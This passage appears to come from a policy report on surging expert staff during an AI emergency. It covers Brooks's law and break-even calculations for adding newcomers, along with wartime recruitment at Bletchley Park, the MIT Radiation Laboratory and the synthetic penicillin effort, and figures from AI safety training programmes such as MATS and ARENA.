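VaccinateCA could keep adding callers because each phone call was a separate job that took minutes to learn. Most repairs to a failing AI system would be harder to split into separate jobs, and newcomers would have to learn the system from the people busy repairing it. The computer scientist Fred Brooks found this problem so common in software that he stated it as a law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

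Brooks learned this at IBM, where in 1964 he became manager of Operating System/360, the software for a new family of mainframe computers. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) admits that the system was late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. More than 1,000 people worked on it at the peak, and it took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. The book's essays draw on that experience and on talks with other managers. Brooks says he is "oversimplifying outrageously" when he states the law. He thought a small team would have been too slow, because even on assumptions generous to it, ten excellent programmers would have needed ten years.

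### Why newcomers slow a team down

The first delay comes from training new staff. Experienced staff have to explain the technology, the goals and the plan of work to them, and get little else done meanwhile.

Adding people also increases the communication a team needs. If every member of a team of *n* people has to coordinate with every other, the number of links is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Growing from ten people to fifteen more than doubles the links, from 45 to 105. This is the worst case. If the five newcomers formed their own team, with a single link to the original group, there would be only 56 links.

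The third problem is that some work cannot be divided at all. Brooks compares it to pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned. Debugging is often like this, because programmers may not find the second fault until they have fixed the first. Brooks advises managers to reserve half the schedule for testing, so most of the work left near the end of a late project is the hardest kind to divide.

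*A fourth explanation to Brooks' Law* (2019) adds group psychology to the explanations, arguing that a team has to develop as a group before it works well.

In Brooks's main example, training alone does not make the late project later. Three programmers have four months for a job of 12 person-months, but after two months they have done only the first quarter. Nine person-months remain, so without help they will finish at the end of the fifth month. The manager adds two people, and one of the original programmers spends the third month training them while the other two keep working. That leaves 7 person-months for five people. They would finish about 4.4 months after the start, which is late but more than two weeks sooner than without help.

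Brooks reaches his gloomier conclusion by also counting the extra testing and the work lost when three people's tasks are split among five. He gives no figures for either, but together they would have to take up another 3 person-months to cancel the gain.

### The break-even deadline

Suppose five newcomers join a crisis team of ten. For four weeks they produce nothing, and each takes up half of an experienced person's time. After that they work as well as anyone else. Training costs the team 10 person-weeks (5 × ½ × 4), and the newcomers then add 5 person-weeks of work every week, so they need two more weeks to repay the cost. The team breaks even six weeks after they arrive. In general:

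break-even deadline = ramp-up time × (1 + mentoring share)

net gain = number of newcomers × (deadline − break-even deadline)

The second formula holds for any deadline after the ramp-up ends. Shape of Code's *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law* (2014) derives an equivalent condition. The number of newcomers does not affect the break-even deadline, so when the deadline is too close, calling in more people would only multiply the loss.

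These formulas leave out the time spent on coordination. If each pair of colleagues talks for half an hour a week, the 60 additional pairs use 60 person-hours a week, or 1.5 working weeks of one person's time. The last column below includes this time.

| Deadline after newcomers arrive | Net person-weeks, ignoring coordination | Net person-weeks, with coordination |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | −5 | −12.5 |
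| 6 weeks | 0 | −9 |
| 60 days | 13 | 0 |
| 12 weeks | 30 | 12 |
| 26 weeks | 100 | 61 |

Just half an hour a week delays the break-even point from six weeks to 60 days, the shorter of the two waiting periods Amodei suggests.

Mentoring also lowers the earlier estimates for a cleared reservist, which counted only the reservist's own work. If the reservist needs 14 days to learn the work and takes up half of a mentor's time while learning, the 39 useful days in a 60-day window fall to a net 32. If the work takes 60 days to learn, the 23 useful days in a 90-day window become a net loss of seven days.

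### What the simulations found

In 1991 Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick published a computer simulation of software projects that let them add staff at different times and compare the results. They had interviewed project managers in five organisations, and researchers later ran case studies in five others. According to *Dynamics of Agile Software Development*, an appendix that describes the model, a new employee can complete half a task a day and an experienced one can complete a whole task, but experienced staff lose time to training.

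In a simulation, Abdel-Hamid and Madnick found that adding people late always made a project more expensive but did not always make it later. Adding them early was much safer, because newcomers slow the team immediately and it needs weeks to recover. In the 1995 edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks called their study the best treatment of the subject, but pointed out that the simulation left out the work of redividing tasks. He kept his law as a rule of thumb to stop managers from adding people by instinct.

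The milder result depends partly on what the modellers assumed about beginners. Someone who works at half speed from the first day can take up almost half of a colleague's time without slowing the team. McGill University's *Forrester System Dynamics Modelling of Software Development*, a student exercise, makes even more favourable assumptions. Newcomers produce 0.8 units of work a day during 20 days of training, and each takes up a quarter of the time of an experienced person who produces 1.2. Each newcomer therefore adds 0.5 units a day from the start, before communication costs. Whether Brooks's law holds for a given team depends largely on how much newcomers can do in their first few weeks, which a manager can find out only by watching them work.

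Turnover adds to the delay. Abdel-Hamid's *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation* found in simulations that staff departures, and the rates at which projects hire and absorb people, could raise cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60%. This is a strong reason not to rotate surge staff quickly. Under the 60-day limit on Schedule A appointments, experts could have to leave just as the team in the example with coordination costs broke even.

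### Evidence from real projects

Few studies test the law directly by comparing late projects that added people with similar ones that did not. The largest body of data concerns team size. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) studied 201 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and collaborate on code. The projects had more than 100,000 developers in total, in teams of two to well over 800 people. On several measures of output, they found that the average developer produced less in larger teams. Changes in how people worked together could explain the decline.

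Total output can rise even when output per person falls. If a team grew from 10 to 15 people and each person produced 20% less, the team would still produce 20% more. An emergency team working full time might also behave differently from GitHub projects, which consist largely of people who come and go as they like. Gote and colleagues counted anyone who had contributed in the previous 42 weeks as a team member.

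Earlier researchers disagreed about whether productivity rises or falls as teams grow. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) compares a study that found falling productivity with one in which output grew faster than team size. One group had chosen popular projects with more than 50 active developers, and the other had sampled projects at random. Gote and colleagues found that poor selection and measurement can make productivity falsely appear to rise with team size, which makes their own finding that it falls more credible. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes evidence that teams do better when a few developers do most of the work and integrate occasional contributions from others.

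Commercial data suggest that large teams add more to a project's cost than to its length. QSM, a company that sells tools for estimating software projects, found that projects with large teams did not take notably longer than average. But they had more defects, and they cost about three times the average for a system of 50,000 lines of code and almost eight times the average for one of a million lines. A government facing a catastrophe might accept the expense, but the defects are more serious where a faulty repair could cause a blackout. QSM compared large teams with average ones, so its figures do not isolate the effect of adding people late.

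Brooks's 1995 edition reports a study by Richard Stutzke of a real project in which managers doubled the staff after a delay midway through and still met the original schedule. This case disproves the law as an absolute rule, but it cannot show how often adding people late works.

Even a well-staffed project has a minimum duration. The same edition cites Barry Boehm's study of 63 software projects, mostly in aerospace, which found that the cheapest schedule in months is 2.5 times the cube root of the effort in person-months. A job of 64 person-months should therefore take ten months. Hardly any project succeeded in less than three-quarters of the calculated time, or seven and a half months in this case, however many people worked on it. An article in Communications of the ACM (2019) dismisses Brooks's law as an old saw but defends a similar rule about the shortest possible schedule. The limit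 applies to building new software, and an emergency patch may be much quicker. But the limit is still a reason to doubt any crisis plan that requires a large new monitoring system within 90 days.

### When extra people help

The software engineer Steve McConnell repeated Brooks's law for years before deciding it was wrong. In *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (1999), he argues that it applies only in the last phase of a project, and that managers usually think they are in that phase long before they are. For example, a team that expects to finish in three weeks turns down help, then finishes six months later, when newcomers would have had plenty of time to become useful. McConnell also thinks Brooks's example exaggerates how long training takes, since three people could hardly produce enough in two months to need a month of explanation.

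His argument about timing applies well to AI emergencies, because nobody is likely to know how long one will last. A manager who wrongly expects a long crisis loses some of the experts' time when it is most needed, and one who wrongly expects a short crisis may be understaffed for months. If the end date is uncertain, a reasonable compromise is to bring in a few people immediately and start training them on work that would matter in a longer crisis. Legal waiting periods are easier to plan for because their end dates are known.

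Separable tasks are the clearest exception. Madachy's *Software Process Concurrence* contrasts putting up a ten-storey building, where each floor has to wait for the one below, with translating a program from one computer language to another. Each programmer can translate a different piece, and only the final assembly has to wait for all of them. Hsia, Hsu and Kung similarly concluded in 1999, in a passage quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Brooks's law*, that adding people always raises a project's cost but delays it only if enough of its tasks have to be done in sequence. The Guard members who installed software on thousands of devices in Saint Paul could divide their work easily, but tracing a backdoor in a single model would be much harder to share out.

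Newcomers who already know the system need little training. A former employee who helped build a model could start far sooner than an equally able stranger, although the model may have changed. Knowing the type of problem also helps, which partly explains why the HealthCare.gov rescue seemed to be an exception to Brooks's law. Stutzke advised late arrivals to work within the team's existing process and not try to improve it. The HealthCare.gov team did the opposite and succeeded, but it had White House support and the existing process was plainly failing.

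Managers can also limit how many people the newcomers distract. A reader's comment on Shape of Code's post describes a method called "Child Care", in which one experienced colleague answers all the newcomers' questions. In the example above, one full-time mentor for all five newcomers would reduce the mentoring each receives from half of a colleague's time to a fifth. If the newcomers still learned just as fast, the break-even deadline would fall from six weeks to 4.8. With a five-week deadline, the team would gain one person-week instead of losing five. The method works only if the mentor knows most of the system, and a team may be especially reluctant to spare such a person.

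### Ramp-up times and AI coding tools

The ramp-up times in Brooks's example (a month) and McGill's exercise (20 days) are both assumptions. Shape of Code looked for data on the cost of training people on software projects and found none that fitted the formula. Ramp-up time is likely to vary widely between people, and AI safety research may take longer to learn than ordinary programming. Organisers of a reserve could collect their own figures in exercises by recording how long each member takes to complete a useful task alone and how many hours colleagues spend helping before then.

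AI tools seem to make a newcomer's first days easier. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which developers worked with programming tools that many of them did not know. The median time to finish the first task was 30.7% shorter for those with AI assistants, and participants said the assistants made it easier to get started. Developers in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) also reported that AI helped them understand code and try unfamiliar languages. But they found that it could make errors or ignore a codebase's usual practices, which a newcomer would find hard to notice.

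If AI shortened the whole four-week ramp-up by 30.7%, the break-even deadline in the example would fall from six weeks to about 4.2, and the team would gain about four person-weeks by a five-week deadline. This assumes a lot, because finishing one task faster is different from learning a system well enough to work on it alone.

AI tools may help people who already know the code more than they help newcomers. *LACY* (2026) cites a study in which experienced contributors using AI tools provided expert-level insights 70% of the time, compared with 48% for less experienced participants. The experienced group would probably have done better without AI too, so the gap does not measure what the tools added. If AI does help veterans more, they could finish more of the work before a newcomer catches up, which would weaken the case for bringing in outsiders.

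All these findings come from tools that newer coding agents have surpassed, so current agents may shorten ramp-up considerably more. They could also reduce the mentoring share by answering routine questions. Newcomers will still need to ask colleagues about anything nobody wrote down, such as why the team rejected an obvious repair last week or who may approve a shutdown. A daily log of the crisis team's decisions would make that knowledge available to newcomers and their AI tools.

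## Scientists and code-breakers recruited in the Second World War

Britain and the United States moved thousands of outsiders into urgent technical work during the Second World War, and some of them produced results within weeks. Mathematicians from Cambridge helped read German military messages at Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London. American physicists built a working microwave radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 55 days. Both groups started from other people's earlier work.

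### The professors on Denniston's list

Bletchley Park was the wartime headquarters of the Government Code and Cypher School, the British agency that read other countries' coded messages. In 1938 and 1939 the School's head, Alastair Denniston, looked for recruits at Oxford and Cambridge. His colleague Josh Cooper recalls in Spartacus Educational's *Alastair Denniston* that he dined at several colleges and got dons to promise to attend a training course. Denniston could not tell them what the work would be, according to MacTutor's *William Gordon Welchman*. Churchill College's *Cambridge Alumni for Codebreakers event 2022* (2022) describes another recruiter, who searched both universities' lists of staff and students for suitable names.

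Denniston put the best candidates on an "emergency list" for call-up if war came. The mathematician Alan Turing attended one of the first courses and then joined meetings about Enigma, the German military cipher machine. Denniston reportedly let him take secret papers back to Cambridge (Spartacus Educational, *Gordon Welchman*). Gordon Welchman, another Cambridge mathematician, took the short course in 1938. He reported for duty on 4 September 1939, the day after Britain declared war, according to Bletchley Park's biography of him. Dennis Babbage, who had also trained before the war, did not arrive until January 1940.

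This was a standby roster, and it worked better than ALERT's list of volunteers. Denniston had met many of the people on it and had tried some of them out on real problems. The declared war also gave the dons a reason to come and their colleges a reason to release them. An ambiguous AI emergency might not give experts and their employers the same reasons.

### What the Poles handed over

Enigma scrambled each letter through a set of rotating wheels. Operators on the same network used the same daily key, so anyone who found the key could read all of that network's messages for 24 hours. A team of three Polish mathematicians, Marian Rejewski, Henryk Zygalski and Jerzy Rozycki, had been breaking Enigma for years. Welchman (1986) recounts in *From Polish Bomba to British Bombe* that in July 1939, with a German invasion close, the Poles gave the British and French their methods and working copies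 of the machine. The British had nearly found their own solution but had missed one guess that looks obvious in hindsight.

The most important Polish method at the time was Zygalski's. German operators enciphered each message's wheel setting twice, which left a pattern that code-breakers could search for by stacking large numbers of perforated sheets. Bletchley seems to have begun making the sheets in August.

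Dilly Knox, the veteran in charge of the Enigma work, sent Welchman, a gifted newcomer, to another building to study call signs. Because of secrecy, nobody told Welchman about the sheets, a Polish idea, so he spent time reinventing them. He soon succeeded, and only then learned that colleagues were already producing them.

Welchman realised from the call signs, however, that the messages belonged to one large communications system, and that Bletchley would need far more than a few clever people solving puzzles. He wrote a plan to connect the radio operators who intercepted messages, the code-breakers, the staff who decoded the texts and the officers who interpreted them. Denniston's deputy, Edward Travis, won approval for it, and recruitment began before the end of 1939. Within four months Welchman had made a major contribution, as much in organisation as in mathematics. He claimed that without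 this early start the intelligence from Enigma might never have amounted to much. He had an interest in saying so, but what happened next supports his claim.

Bletchley began to read wartime Enigma messages occasionally in mid-January 1940. Welchman puts the date at about 17 January, 135 days after he arrived and almost six months after the Poles shared their methods. Even with Polish help, the code-breakers would not have read any wartime Enigma messages before the end of a 90-day crisis that began in September 1939.

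In May 1940, soon after invading France, the Germans stopped enciphering the wheel setting twice, and the sheets became useless. An idea from John Herivel, a recruit who had arrived in late January, helped to replace them. Welchman had been his tutor at Cambridge. Herivel guessed that a lazy operator, after setting up his machine for the day, might leave the wheels almost where they were and give away much of the key in his first message. According to Churchill College, the idea first worked on about 10 May, some 100 days after Herivel arrived. It worked only once enough German operators had become careless.

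The team relied on Herivel's idea and other ways of exploiting German mistakes until the first bombes arrived months later. The bombe, a machine designed by Turing, tested possible Enigma settings against a guess at part of the German text. Welchman added a component called the diagonal board, which made it much more powerful. Work on the bombe had started in August 1939, so Bletchley was preparing a second method before it had used the first. A team that relies on one test for dangerous behaviour in AI models would also be wise to prepare a second method early.

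### Typists, radio operators and clerks

By the autumn of 1941, Bletchley Park was no longer short of mathematicians but could not get enough typists and unskilled staff. Turing, Welchman and two colleagues wrote directly to Winston Churchill about the shortage. Wikipedia's *Bletchley Park* quotes his order to give them all they wanted "on extreme priority".

The historian Smith argues in *Bletchley Park and Big Science* (2021) that the familiar story of a few eccentric geniuses hides an industrial-scale operation. About 10,000 people worked for the Y Service, the network that intercepted enemy signals and sent them to Bletchley. One station had 1,300 operators and 196 radio sets. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Jewish Personnel at Bletchley Park*, another 7,000 to 8,000 people worked in three shifts at Bletchley itself at some point in the war. In a separate chapter, Smith corrects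 the impression that Bletchley's staff were mostly male scholars.

Most of these people did not need to know how to break Enigma. An operator could write down Morse code accurately, and a typist could decode a message once someone else had found the key. This let the agency add thousands of people without each one burdening Turing or Welchman, and so avoid the worst effects of Brooks's law.

### Japanese in six months

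Some newcomers had to learn a new skill. When Japan entered the war in December 1941, Britain had too few people who could read Japanese. John Tiltman, a senior code-breaker, persuaded Oswald Tuck, a retired naval officer and experienced teacher, to run a six-month course in Bedford. The first class met on 2 February 1942, 57 days after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

The first Japanese course at Bedford had about 20 students, and Tiltman's recruiters chose classicists, according to the British Academy's *Humanities scholars who worked in military intelligence in the Second World War* (2015). They knew no Japanese, but years of Latin and Greek had taught them to work through difficult texts. The results exceeded the organisers' expectations. Graduates went on to the naval, army and air sections at Bletchley, and some returned to Bedford to teach. The school ran 11 courses, according to MK Heritage.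 If the others were a similar size, it trained about 220 people.

Other Japanese courses took much longer. *The Dulwich Boys and their Successors* describes an 18-month course for schoolboys at the School of Oriental and African Studies in London. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the longer courses, because Bedford's students were older and mainly had to read intercepted messages, whereas some military linguists had to question prisoners. But Bedford's narrow focus is also the reason to copy it, because a course can be short if the organiser knows exactly which task the students will do.

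Six months is still a long time in an emergency. The first class assembled 57 days after Pearl Harbor and took about 180 days to train. The same timetable would leave about 128 days for useful work in a one-year crisis and none in a 90-day one. Army procedures could add to the delay. A student called up in January 1943 spent six weeks on basic military training before starting at Bedford, according to an account published by Bletchley Park. In a second account from Bletchley Park, the War Office threatened to arrest another student during the language lessons for failing to report for conscription. That student went on to a short course in cryptography after the lessons.

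### From a British magnetron to American radar

Radar finds an object by sending radio pulses and timing their echoes. With shorter waves, a smaller antenna can produce a narrower beam, so a radar set can fit in an aircraft and tell two nearby targets apart. In the summer of 1940 American researchers wanted to use microwaves about 10 centimetres long, but had no device that could produce strong enough pulses. British physicists had just invented one, the cavity magnetron. A mission under Sir Henry Tizard brought it to the United States that September, and over three weeks the British visitors and an American committee planned the research, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

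Most of the dates below come from *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968), the official history of the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development. The entry for 30 October is from Wikipedia's article *MIT Radiation Laboratory*.

| Date | Event | Days since the Americans saw the magnetron |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September 1940 | British visitors show the magnetron to members of the American committee | 0 |
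| 18 October | The committee recommends a laboratory at MIT | 20 |
| 30 October | About two dozen recruits attend a briefing over lunch and promise secrecy | 32 |
| 10 November | Work begins at the Radiation Laboratory | 43 |
| 4 January 1941 | The first set detects buildings across the river | 98 |
| 7 February | It tracks a small plane two and a half miles away | 132 |
| 10 March | An airborne set detects planes up to five miles away | 163 |
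| 1 April 1942 | An American bomber finds a German submarine by radar from 11 miles away and attacks it | 550 |

The recruits were mostly nuclear physicists. They knew little about radar but had worked with high-frequency equipment on particle accelerators, so they already had much of the skill they needed. They also had a British radar expert on staff, the magnetron, and five large companies making parts. With this help, they had a working radar set 55 days after they started.

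Equipment that crews could use in combat took far longer to develop. At the end of 1941, after more than a year of work, no American microwave set was in regular service. In an AI crisis, a small team might build a promising monitoring tool in two months but need another year to make it reliable for every company that wanted it.

The laboratory built its first radar set with a few dozen people and grew mainly afterwards. It started with 30 physicists, according to the American Institute of Physics. Baxter puts the total staff at 450 at the start of 1942, more than 1,700 by the end of that year, 2,700 a year later, and nearly 4,000 at the peak. The laboratory eventually designed almost half the radar deployed in the war.

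Spreading the new people across projects helped the laboratory avoid the trouble that growth on that scale would normally cause. During 1942 the number of radar systems under development rose from 20 to nearly 50, so staff per system, including support staff, rose only from about 23 to 34 while the laboratory almost quadrupled in size.

Having everyone in one place also helped. The government had first planned to leave scientists at their own universities, which was popular and quick. By 29 August 1940, two months after it was founded, the National Defense Research Committee had approved chemistry contracts with 19 institutions, and universities started work before the paperwork was ready. Linus Pauling heard at a meeting on 3 October that the Navy needed an oxygen meter for aircrew. After several days' thought he realised that oxygen differs from other common gases in its magnetism, and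 designed a meter that used the difference. But as the work grew, the chemists could not meet often enough to share what they knew, so the committee set up central laboratories for them too. Experts can stay at their own institutions to work on a question that one person can answer, but they may have to move to work on a larger problem together.

### Registers and personal acquaintance

In the First World War, Britain let Henry Moseley, one of the best physicists of his generation, go to the front, where he was killed. Partly to avoid such waste, Britain and the United States built registers of experts for the next war.

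Britain's Ministry of Labour set up its Central Register of people with scientific, technical and professional qualifications shortly before the war. *O Cadastro Americano do Pessoal Científico e Especializado*, a Brazilian article on the American scheme, explains that the United States began in the summer of 1940, when the federal government realised it had no organised record of who could do what. Its National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel registered 690,000 people on punch cards for $1.5 million, or about $2.20 each. In January 1941 President Roosevelt wrote to the roster's director that it was "working out so well", in a letter that Swann Galleries later offered for sale.

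Recruiters were less impressed with the Roster. Baxter writes that it was invaluable for finding out which American scientists spoke Italian, but that recruiters used it more for the rank and file than for key people. They already knew the leading chemists and physicists, who recommended promising younger ones. In 1941, officials estimated that the country had 6,800 physicists and 60,000 chemists, but they relied on people's own descriptions of their abilities, and thousands of those counted could not do research.

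Nobody seems to have counted how many key recruits came through either register. Turing, Welchman, Babbage and Herivel came to Bletchley through university contacts. Lee DuBridge, the Radiation Laboratory's director, and Kenneth Bainbridge, one of its first physicists, came through Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel laureate at Berkeley who knew almost everyone in the field. All six came through people they knew, but six famous people are a poor sample. The Roster was still building its index two months after the laboratory opened, so it could hardly have supplied the laboratory's first staff.

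Recruiting through personal contacts works less well once the well-known people have jobs. A Harvard laboratory that developed ways to jam enemy radar was so short of physicists that it retrained some chemists and biologists. More than half its technical staff were amateur radio operators. An organiser of an AI reserve could begin by asking a dozen respected researchers whom they would want to work with, then use a register to find the next few hundred people and those with rare combinations of skills.

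The Roster may have helped most by keeping scientists in their jobs. From 1943 it maintained a list of researchers whom the armed forces should not draft. Radar research depended on young people because the field was so new that older engineers had little relevant experience. In March 1944, 290 of the Radiation Laboratory's 925 technical staff were 25 or under. That spring an official in Massachusetts planned to refuse exemptions to at least 50 radar experts, and the list survived only after weeks of argument in Washington. The research agency and its contractors eventually lost 64 of the 9,766 people for whom they had requested exemptions, but they had not requested exemptions for many others because approval seemed hopeless.

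Germany did much worse. Its leaders expected a short war, drafted thousands of scientists into the military and stopped basic radar research in 1940. They released several thousand to laboratories in 1943, too late to make much difference.

### Fast vetting and the spies it missed

Recruiters also relied on personal recommendations for much of the vetting. The first Radiation Laboratory recruits signed a secrecy agreement over lunch and started work 11 days later, whereas a modern Top Secret clearance usually takes months.

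Vannevar Bush, who had led the American research effort, was wrong when he wrote in his January 1946 foreword to Baxter's history, "There were no disloyalties, or so few as to be negligible." Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who joined Britain's atomic bomb project in 1941 and later worked at Los Alamos, had given the Soviet Union details of the bomb. He confessed in 1950. John Cairncross had passed the Soviets German messages decoded at Bletchley Park. Julius Rosenberg, an engineer with the US Army's Signal Corps, had supplied them with a proximity fuze, the device that let a shell explode near its target without hitting it.

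Slower checks might not have stopped them. British security officials had reports that Fuchs was a communist and approved him anyway, because the project needed physicists. Cairncross had studied at Cambridge, so he came from the circle Denniston trusted. Friends can judge whether somebody is a good mathematician far better than whether he is a spy. The three men also had years of access to material worth stealing, which strengthens the case for limiting what quickly vetted people can copy.

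### The chemists who failed to make penicillin

Bletchley and the Radiation Laboratory are famous because they succeeded. Wartime governments also assigned talented people to urgent projects that achieved little, and the search for synthetic penicillin was one of the largest.

In 1941 the only way to produce penicillin was to grow mould, which was expensive and gave tiny, impure yields. Alfred Newton Richards, who chaired the American Committee on Medical Research, doubted that this would ever supply an army, so he also backed an attempt to make the drug chemically (Short, *Antibacterial Warfare*, 2021). American and British chemists were optimistic. In late 1943 the US government signed up eight drug and chemical companies and two universities (Swann, *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II*, 1983). The three advisers who chose them appear to have had two days to do so and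 may have relied on what they already knew about the companies.

By December 1945 the chemists still had no practical process for synthesising penicillin, and the government withdrew its support. John Sheehan of MIT achieved the first complete synthesis in 1957. During the war, manufacturers had learned to grow the mould throughout deep tanks instead of only on the surface. American supplies at the end of 1942 were enough for only 100 patients, but by early 1945 monthly production was 40 to 50 times what it had been when the programme began.

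The search added nothing to the supply of penicillin during the war, but it was a reasonable gamble, since a pound of the pure drug still cost about $45,000 to make in April 1944. A team at Cornell later made a small amount of one type of penicillin, and Time's *Man-Made Penicillin* credits the wartime chemists with much of the groundwork.

The chemists had talent, money and urgency, but no equivalent of the magnetron or the Polish methods, because nobody knew the structure of the molecule they were trying to build. Two Oxford chemists proposed the correct structure in late 1943, but Merck's laboratory could not confirm it, and the question remained open until January 1945.

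The chemists also had fewer signs of progress. The radar team detected an echo from a building, then from a plane at two and a half miles, then from one at five. A code-breaker with the right key saw German words appear. A chemist whose synthesis was nearly right had nothing to give a patient and could not tell how much work remained.

The companies worked in their own laboratories and needed legal protection before they could safely share results with competitors. Swann notes that they got it in December 1943 by one account and in June 1944 by another. AI companies that had to work together in an emergency could face the same problem and would do better to settle it in advance.

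Growing mould was easier to expand because 19 companies could each build a plant and hire people to run it. A government with a few hundred AI specialists should therefore be careful about assigning most of them to invent new ways to make models safe. Unless somebody already has a promising method, more of the specialists may be useful in testing models and installing protections known to work.

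## What newcomers can do in AI safety, and how soon

Newcomers can help test AI models or install known protections only if they learn the work before the emergency ends. Nobody has measured how long learning it takes in a real AI crisis. The best evidence comes from fellowships and courses that prepare people for AI safety work, because several publish figures on whom they admit and what those people do next.

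### Four training programmes

MATS, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, pairs newcomers with established researchers for a full-time project of 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows can then apply for another 6 to 12 months, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months. OpenAI (2026) announced a similar fellowship that started on 14 September and ends on 5 February 2027, so it has no results yet. ARENA is a five-week course in London that teaches technical skills mainly through programming exercises.

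The MATS admission figures below come from its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, and the employment figure comes from its website. Anthropic and ARENA published their own figures in 2026.

| Programme | Length | Admission | Help from mentors | Published work | Later jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10–12 weeks | 126 offers to 2,203 applicants (5.7%) | At least an hour a week | 14% of the newest group measured, after about six months | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in the field |
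| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | – | "Close mentorship" | Over 65% | Over 35% joined Anthropic |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Almost 5 months | – | "Ongoing mentorship" | Due by February 2027 | Too early |
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 5 weeks | 26 finished, from 571 applicants (4.6%) | Teaching assistants in the room | Not a goal | 6 of 26 had jobs lined up |

None of these programmes could admit people fast enough to help in a short crisis. ARENA opened applications on 24 February 2026 and began teaching 90 days later, on 25 May. OpenAI's fellows started 161 days after the company announced the programme. An organiser would have to choose and train people beforehand, or recruit people who had already finished a programme.

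The publication figures depend heavily on how long fellows have had to publish. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 12 of the 87 fellows (14%) in the newest cohort had a publication after about six months, compared with 59% and 77% in the two previous cohorts. Many fellows in those earlier cohorts also stayed for an extension, which MATS has recently granted to about 80% of those who applied. Over 80% of Anthropic's fellows had papers when it advertised for applicants in early 2026. The lower figure of 65% may include more people who have only just finished.

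Newcomers may be useful well before they publish a paper. A fellow may, for example, find an error in a colleague's experiment months before publishing anything. But some fellows publish quickly because their mentors have already done the hardest part, which is coming up with project ideas. Anthropic's researchers pitch ideas to the fellows, who choose one and develop it with the researcher's help. One fellow devised a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of examples, and Anthropic made the method a key part of the safeguards on its models. The fellow did this within four months, with a mentor and a well-chosen problem. In an emergency, somebody would have to choose problems just as carefully in less time.

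### Why the figures flatter the training

These programmes admit people who were likely to do well anyway. Of the 26 people who finished ARENA's summer course, 12 had or were working towards doctorates, and eight already had experience in AI safety. Anthropic doesn't require its fellows to have a doctorate or experience in machine learning, but it chooses them for their ability to do research.

The employment figures have the same weakness. All six of ARENA's job offers came before the course began, so they did not result from it. Two other participants entered a hiring process because of contacts they made there. In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 alumni credited the programme with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional contacts and 21 with a mentor's reference. Contacts and references help someone get a job without making them faster at the work. The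 survey was voluntary, and MATS treats its results as an upper limit because successful alumni were more likely to answer.

MATS could get better evidence of what its fellowship adds by following the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list, who came close to admission, and comparing them with the 126 who got offers.

Choosing people from their applications is also unreliable. MATS (2026) found that applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. The test may look worse than it is, because mentors never rated the people it helped to reject. Still, an organiser who wants a reliable roster should give candidates a real task, as Denniston did with some of his code-breakers, instead of relying on their CVs.

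### Learning to run an evaluation

ARENA asked participants to rate their skills before and after the course, and to estimate how long they would have needed to learn each topic alone. The course spent a week on each topic below.

| Topic | Skill before (of 10) | Skill after (of 10) | Estimated weeks to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basics of neural networks | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
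| Reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

Evaluations had the shortest estimate by far, and participants' confidence rose the most there. ARENA's course in January and February produced a similar rise, from 4.5 to 7.9. This is encouraging for surge staffing, because evaluators are the specialists an emergency is most likely to need.

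But participants were judging their own skills, on the last day of a course they had enjoyed. Some also wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including which baseline to compare a score with and how to tell whether a difference could be due to chance. In an emergency, an evaluator who can build a test but can't judge what the score means might call a dangerous model safe. A week or two of training therefore seems enough to learn the tools but not to work without supervision.

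### What organisations could not find

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Their most common problem was a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. Without enough supervisors, organisations hired mainly people who could work alone from the start. Some managers said three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who did well only under close guidance.

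They found that the hardest skill to teach was research taste, the ability to judge which questions to pursue and when to drop one. A crisis team can manage with only a few people who have it, provided those people set the tasks for everyone else.

Frontier AI companies also needed engineers who could work in large production codebases, the software behind products that millions of people use. A change that makes a model refuse more harmful requests may also make it worse at coding or following instructions, and nobody outside the company can practise balancing those effects on the real system. The companies therefore tend to fill these jobs from their own engineering staff. Candidates for policy jobs mainly lacked experience inside government, and many who were technically strong did not know which agencies existed or how regulators worked.

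Senior engineers also got more out of AI coding tools. They noticed and corrected badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accepted it and produced software that others had to rewrite. Some managers expected to need fewer junior staff within two to five years, as AI systems take over more routine work.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of hiring evidence from spring 2026, describes further shortages. Nearly half the AI company jobs listed on a leading careers site for the field called for information security skills, yet few programmes trained people in AI security. Organisations could hire accountants and lawyers from other fields, but wanted programme managers who already knew AI safety. They had particular trouble finding experienced heads of operations, and a vacancy in that role can prevent an organisation from hiring anyone else.

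The review relies heavily on MATS and a few other sources, and its author had worked in the field for only four months. MATS also trains the people whose skills it was asking about. The shortage of supervisors is still believable, because MATS had little to gain from finding that the field could not absorb the junior researchers it trains.

### Experienced people from other fields

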